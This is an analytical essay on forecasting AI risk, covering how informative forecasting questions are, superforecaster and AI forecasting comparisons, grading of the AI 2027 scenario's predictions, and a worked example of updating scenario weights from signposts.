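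Participants expected their forecasts to change little even if AI solved one of the listed mathematical problems, which include the Collatz conjecture and the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic expected to move from about 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's median forecast was slightly lower if AI succeeded than if it failed. These are rough judgments, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question.

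A question with a low VOI can still identify a useful warning sign. Sceptics said they would put the risk at 1.3 per cent, more than ten times their usual figure, if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. They gave that a chance of about 0.2 per cent, so the question's VOI was almost zero. A government would still want to watch for such disasters, since watching takes little effort and the news would be so bad.

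Better questions might not have closed much more of the gap, because the groups disagree largely about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, to a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. If the sceptics are right, most of the evidence that could settle the disagreement will arrive long after 2030. The question rankings are also unreliable because each group had only eleven people. When the researchers resampled the sceptics' answers, they found that the order of most questions in that group's ranking was largely due to chance.

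### Building questions from interviews

*Conditional Trees*, a companion study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), started from experts' own accounts of how AI might lead to extinction. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named an event, at least 10 per cent likely, that would raise their estimate of the risk, then a later event that would raise it further, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Scoblic's scenario writers construct a path to a given future in a similar way. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones, and anyone who draws signposts from scenarios can expect the same tendency.

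The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria and cut these down to a shortlist. Eight superforecasters rated the shortlist, and seven of them also rated popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative about extinction as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

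The best question for 2030 in both camps was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year or kept 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Among the superforecasters, the question scored 3.55 per cent of the maximum. Nearly all of that came from one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent.

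Without that one answer, the interview questions for 2030 would still be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones. But the comparison also favoured the interview questions because they were written to bear on extinction, and the quick judgments of the same eight superforecasters had helped to choose the shortlist. The popular questions had only attracted many users. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that platforms do not aim to maximise VOI.

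The difference in subject matter is more useful to someone designing a cluster. On the platforms, 48 per cent of the topic labels concerned AI capabilities and investment and 7 per cent concerned harm done by AI, compared with 36 and 20 per cent in the interview set. A cluster assembled from questions that are already popular would include many about how fast AI is advancing and very few about its dangers.

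Seven of the superforecasters also judged four of the best questions in combination, which is the closest these studies come to reading a cluster as a whole. They estimated the risk of extinction for each of the sixteen possible sets of answers. If all four events happened, they put the risk at about 10 per cent, which is 10.7 times their starting figure of 0.94 per cent. If none did, they put it at about a third of the starting figure. Multiplying the average increases for the four questions taken singly would raise the risk by a factor of about 1,400, to far above 100 per cent. A few extreme answers inflate those averages, but the exercise shows why analysts cannot score each signpost separately and combine the results afterwards.

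Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series opened the exercise to the public. Its main question, open until 2100, is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before then. In the study's version, AI has to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. Users also forecast four of the most informative indicators, then forecast the main question twice for each indicator, once assuming it occurs and once assuming it does not. Metaculus thus hosts a working cluster of questions on AI, but the cluster covers a single outcome and lacks a set of contrasting scenarios.

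The method is labor-intensive. It required interviews, a team of question writers, and about 20 minutes of each superforecaster's time per shortlisted question. The experts were happy to give interviews but much less keen to rate questions afterwards.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI may be able to take over some of this work. In February 2026 the institute published the fifth wave of its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute had asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, its own test of AI forecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for their answers and that the full report was more nuanced than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.

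By July the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from July 2024, when superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute has to extrapolate statistically across the two years since then. The objection is sound, because the superforecasters in Tetlock's earlier tournament owed part of their accuracy to teamwork and updating.

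*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more serious problem for question clusters. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. By 11 August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The AI system Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. On these questions, parity between the best AI and the best people may mean only that both are about as good as the market. A new question about an AI scenario usually has no market price to start from.

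Other comparisons also put AI close to the top human forecasters but don't settle which is better. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median, but on only two rounds of questions, both already resolved. In July, Astral Codex Ten still expected parity with the best professionals to be about six months away, but reported that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating AI. For the short, precise questions in a cluster, these differences are now too small to matter much.

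Writing questions now takes little effort as well. FutureSearch built an automatic system in which AI agents search the web and propose questions, which other checks then filter. It produced 1,499 questions. The company judges about 96 per cent to be verifiable and unambiguous, which would leave around 60 faulty ones. A team could now write and forecast hundreds of questions for each of several scenarios, whereas Scoblic and Tetlock offered three for "Triumphant China".

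A forecasting question can be clear but uninformative. US growth is easy to verify, but the question had no value to the median participant on either side of the adversarial collaboration. Choosing among hundreds of candidate questions requires conditional forecasts. Nobody has yet scored such forecasts on AI risk, whether made by people or machines, because the outcome is too far off, as it is for forecasts about China in 2050.

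Two partial tests are possible sooner. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters when questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. Researchers could do the same with the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration, since most of their cruxes also resolve by 2030. Consistent answers would show that people can predict their own reactions, but not that those reactions are right. The second test would measure accuracy by having forecasters practise on pairs of events that both resolve within a year. Only pairs whose condition comes true can be scored, so this test would need many questions, which automatic question writing can now supply.

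## AI scenarios and the indicators that could track them

Several groups have written detailed scenarios of AI's future, which the Forecasting Research Institute's questions lacked. Some also named events to watch for, with dates, and people have made forecasts about a few of those events.

### When a question measures secrecy

In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to study how AI might worsen a confrontation between the United States and China. Wehsener and colleagues describe a procedure close to Scoblic and Tetlock's. IST imagined worst-case scenarios, identified the trends that would have to converge to produce them, and wrote questions about those trends with Metaculus. Professional forecasters from the most accurate 2 per cent on the platform answered the questions, most of which covered the period to 2028.

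The main question was whether the United States or China would make a neural network, the type of program behind modern AI, an essential part of its nuclear command systems by January 2028, as judged by public reports available by January 2038. The median forecast was 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

These figures suggest that the United States was more likely to adopt the technology, but the forecasters thought the opposite. They expected China to be readier because it had made AI a strategic priority and had fewer old systems in the way. One forecaster's figures explain the reversal by separating the chance of adoption from the chance that the public would find out:

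United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21

China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105

China gets the lower forecast because it is better at keeping secrets. A "no" would also be weak evidence. On these figures, if no report had appeared by 2038, the forecaster should still think it 66 per cent likely that China had adopted neural networks by 2028, down from 70 per cent. The 8 per cent forecast of a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 has the same problem, because forecasters generally thought a test was more likely than that but doubted that the public would hear of it.

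The United States and China are still opaque about AI's role in nuclear command, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2025) in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, had to supplement official documents with technical journals, media and industry reports to survey AI in American, Chinese and Indian nuclear systems.

Public declarations are much easier to check. In Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021), users gave a 78 per cent chance that the next statement of US nuclear policy would reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. The question resolved yes in October 2022. But a human can keep the final decision while neural networks choose the targets, so the declaration is weak evidence about the systems themselves.

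IST's command question is also too broad to track a worst case. It would resolve yes if a network selected targets, or if one removed noise from a signal while an older system checked its output. The forecasters thought noise removal was one of the more likely uses, so the question could resolve yes with very little change in the risk of war.

That question can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only in 2038. Another of the project's questions concerned China's share of high-impact AI papers, which the professionals expected to reach 30 per cent in 2027. The median of 11 forecasters is 47 per cent on a public version of this question, Metaculus' *What will the share of high impact AI publications from China be* (2023). It is due to resolve in July 2031.

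### A storyline with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Unlike Scoblic, Kokotajlo and his co-authors aim for "predictive accuracy". They later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. FutureSearch, where Scoblic has worked, contributed independent forecasts to the story's numerical supplements.

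Because the AI 2027 scenario includes dates and numbers, people can check its predictions as they come due. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, assessed their own predictions in February 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked a political prediction that came due later.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
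| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI at that value in October 2025 |
| China centralises its AI labs and computing power | by mid-2026 | its labs still compete independently |

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. They gave each category of prediction equal weight, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 per cent in February. They judged most of the qualitative claims to be on pace, including that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them.

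The 65 per cent average obscures how much AI speeds up AI research, the signpost that matters most to the plot. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 per cent of the predicted value. The average came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the *AI 2027* team replied on the blog that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

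By November, the speed-up in AI progress seemed to be ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The February and November estimates use different methods, which may explain part of the change.

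The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both ways. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had shortened only slightly further. Even the team's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November.

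The whole team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the update, but it covers only one company, and its range includes a much smaller acceleration. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time* and found other people shortening their forecasts, but also many sceptics.

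*AI 2027* also has a series of forecasting questions on Metaculus, which ChristianWilliams (2025) announced in *Forecast AI 2027* in June 2025. The series now has 16 questions, covering AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. In Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, traders put the chance that China would nationalise AI research at 9 per cent, which was more sceptical than the scenario and apparently more accurate.

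A single storyline can show how fast the world is moving along it, but it gives little basis for predicting the ending. The ending depends on what companies and governments decide, and Nardo argues that AI forecasters have a much worse record on politics than on technology. In a 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, but he overestimated how much AI propaganda there would be and wrongly expected the internet to divide into ideological blocs. So the signposts that would distinguish "race" from "slowdown" are probably the hardest to forecast.

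### Several futures without probabilities

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or several control its development. In "Take-off", for example, AI automates its own research, while in "Plateau" progress slows and small, cheap models spread widely. Each scenario has two possible endings.

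The "Plateau" scenario describes a 2026 in which models still fumble basic reasoning, good training data is running out and investors are losing interest. By late 2026, progress has slowed further. In reality, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and METR's estimate for November 2026 was double the usual rate of progress. Both "Plateau" and *AI 2027* were right that coding agents would become routine, so this does not help to choose between slow and fast futures.

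Computing power was a poor indicator of AI progress. In the "Plateau" scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 take well over 10²⁷ calculations to train, and progress stalls anyway. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess in February 2026 was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, although capabilities had kept improving. They were very unsure of this because companies keep their training runs secret. Yet the size of the largest training run was one of the two quantities the centre projected for every scenario.

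The other indicator was the score on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. The Centre for Future Generations noted that Metaculus forecasters expected 1.21 by the end of 2025. That equals the centre's figure for its "Take-off" scenario and is close to those for its other fast scenarios. Its gradual scenarios assumed gains of only about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time. Comparing a crowd forecast with the values expected in different futures is close to what Scoblic and Tetlock proposed, and the forecast fit the fast scenarios better. But the centre had chosen not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios.

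The centre built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no parameters, some of which would make good indicators. One is whether anyone has published the weights of a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. Other parameters would be hard to resolve. For example, AI counts as having automated research if it could triple the speed of the whole process, even if nobody uses it that way, and outsiders would struggle to observe an unused ability. The centre also defines a "narrow" American lead over China inconsistently, as less than a year in one passage and at least a year in another.

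Nine such parameters allow 512 combinations, which the centre reduced to about ten storylines by discarding any it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out arms races that begin before AI can automate research, so no scenario would match such a race. It also left out worlds where powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of scenarios that contain a disaster therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

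### Imagined futures and neglected probabilities

Montgomery and Nelson warned in 2020 that readers forget this. Officials who cannot estimate the probabilities of AI conflict turn to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which concentrates on how bad an outcome would be. They then stop asking how likely the frightening scenarios are. According to research that Montgomery and Nelson cite, 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely event. Planning for it put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. IST's project, which started from worst cases, runs a similar risk.

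Despite their criticism, they think scenarios can uncover dangers that extrapolation misses, and they also find fault with probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, once gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement "complete gibberish".

Signposts answer part of the objection. An official alarmed by a story in which China threatens to use nuclear weapons first can see that IST's forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that China would abandon its no-first-use policy by 2028. But a vivid story can also distort people's judgment of how likely each signpost is in each future, and signposts don't correct a poor choice of stories.

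Montgomery and Nelson recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", which avoids heroic assumptions, such as that humankind will soon reach the "singularity", when AI progress runs away from human control. A planner who followed this advice in 2020 would have rejected the plot of *AI 2027*, whose technical predictions have been roughly right so far. It would have been safer to keep the story, give it a low probability and choose a signpost that could raise that probability.

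### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that AI progress will either stall, continue at its usual pace or accelerate, and that planners have defined these futures so that exactly one must happen. They give them 20, 50 and 30 per cent. They also judge that a certain signpost has a 5 per cent chance of occurring if progress stalls, 30 per cent if it continues and 80 per cent if it accelerates. The overall chance of the signpost is then:

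0.20 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.40

If it occurs, each future's new weight is its term in that sum divided by 0.40. For acceleration, this is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60 per cent.

| | Stalls | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Signpost occurs | 2.5% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Signpost does not occur | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| Signpost occurs and is counted twice | 0.2% | 19% | 81% |

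In the last row, the second signpost repeats the first, as another news report of the same measurement would, so the weight on acceleration should stay at 60 per cent. Planners who double count by treating the two as independent will raise it to 81 per cent.

Forecasts can change the weights before the signpost resolves. Suppose good forecasters give it a 60 per cent chance, while the planners' figures imply 40. If the planners trust the forecasters and keep their other judgments, they should average the two middle rows of the table, weighting them 60 to 40. The weight on Acceleration then rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

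All of this depends on how likely the planners think the signpost is in each future. If the signpost had a 60 per cent chance of occurring under steady progress, rather than the 30 per cent they assumed, seeing it would raise the probability of acceleration only to 44 per cent.

### A signpost for early 2027

METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress suggests a signpost that is still open in December 2026. A question with resolution criteria might read:

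> **Will METR estimate that an AI company is making AI progress at least three times as fast as its historical rate?** The question resolves yes if METR publishes a central estimate of 3 or more for any company between 1 January and 31 March 2027. It resolves no if METR publishes one or more estimates in that period and all are below 3, and it is void if METR publishes none. If METR gives only a range, the geometric mean of its two ends counts as the central estimate. Corrections after 31 March do not count.

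The rule for ranges converts METR's earlier range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.97, close to METR's central estimate of 2. The question uses the total pace because METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration was only a guess. Without the rule on voiding, the forecast would partly measure whether METR publishes anything, much as IST's forecast measured secrecy. A separate question could cover whether METR publishes.

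A question's closing date has to leave time to act on the answer. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives estimates for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher that range from about February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. If governments and companies needed six months to agree on a slowdown, an answer on 31 March 2027 would come in time if the milestone arrived at the end of September 2027 or later. With an answer on 31 December 2027, the milestone would have to arrive at the end of June 2028 or later, around the latest of those estimates.

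If the February estimate is right, even the March date is too late, and the only useful warning would be a rise in the forecast during January. An earlier closing date would help, but it would also raise the chance that METR publishes nothing in time and the question is void.
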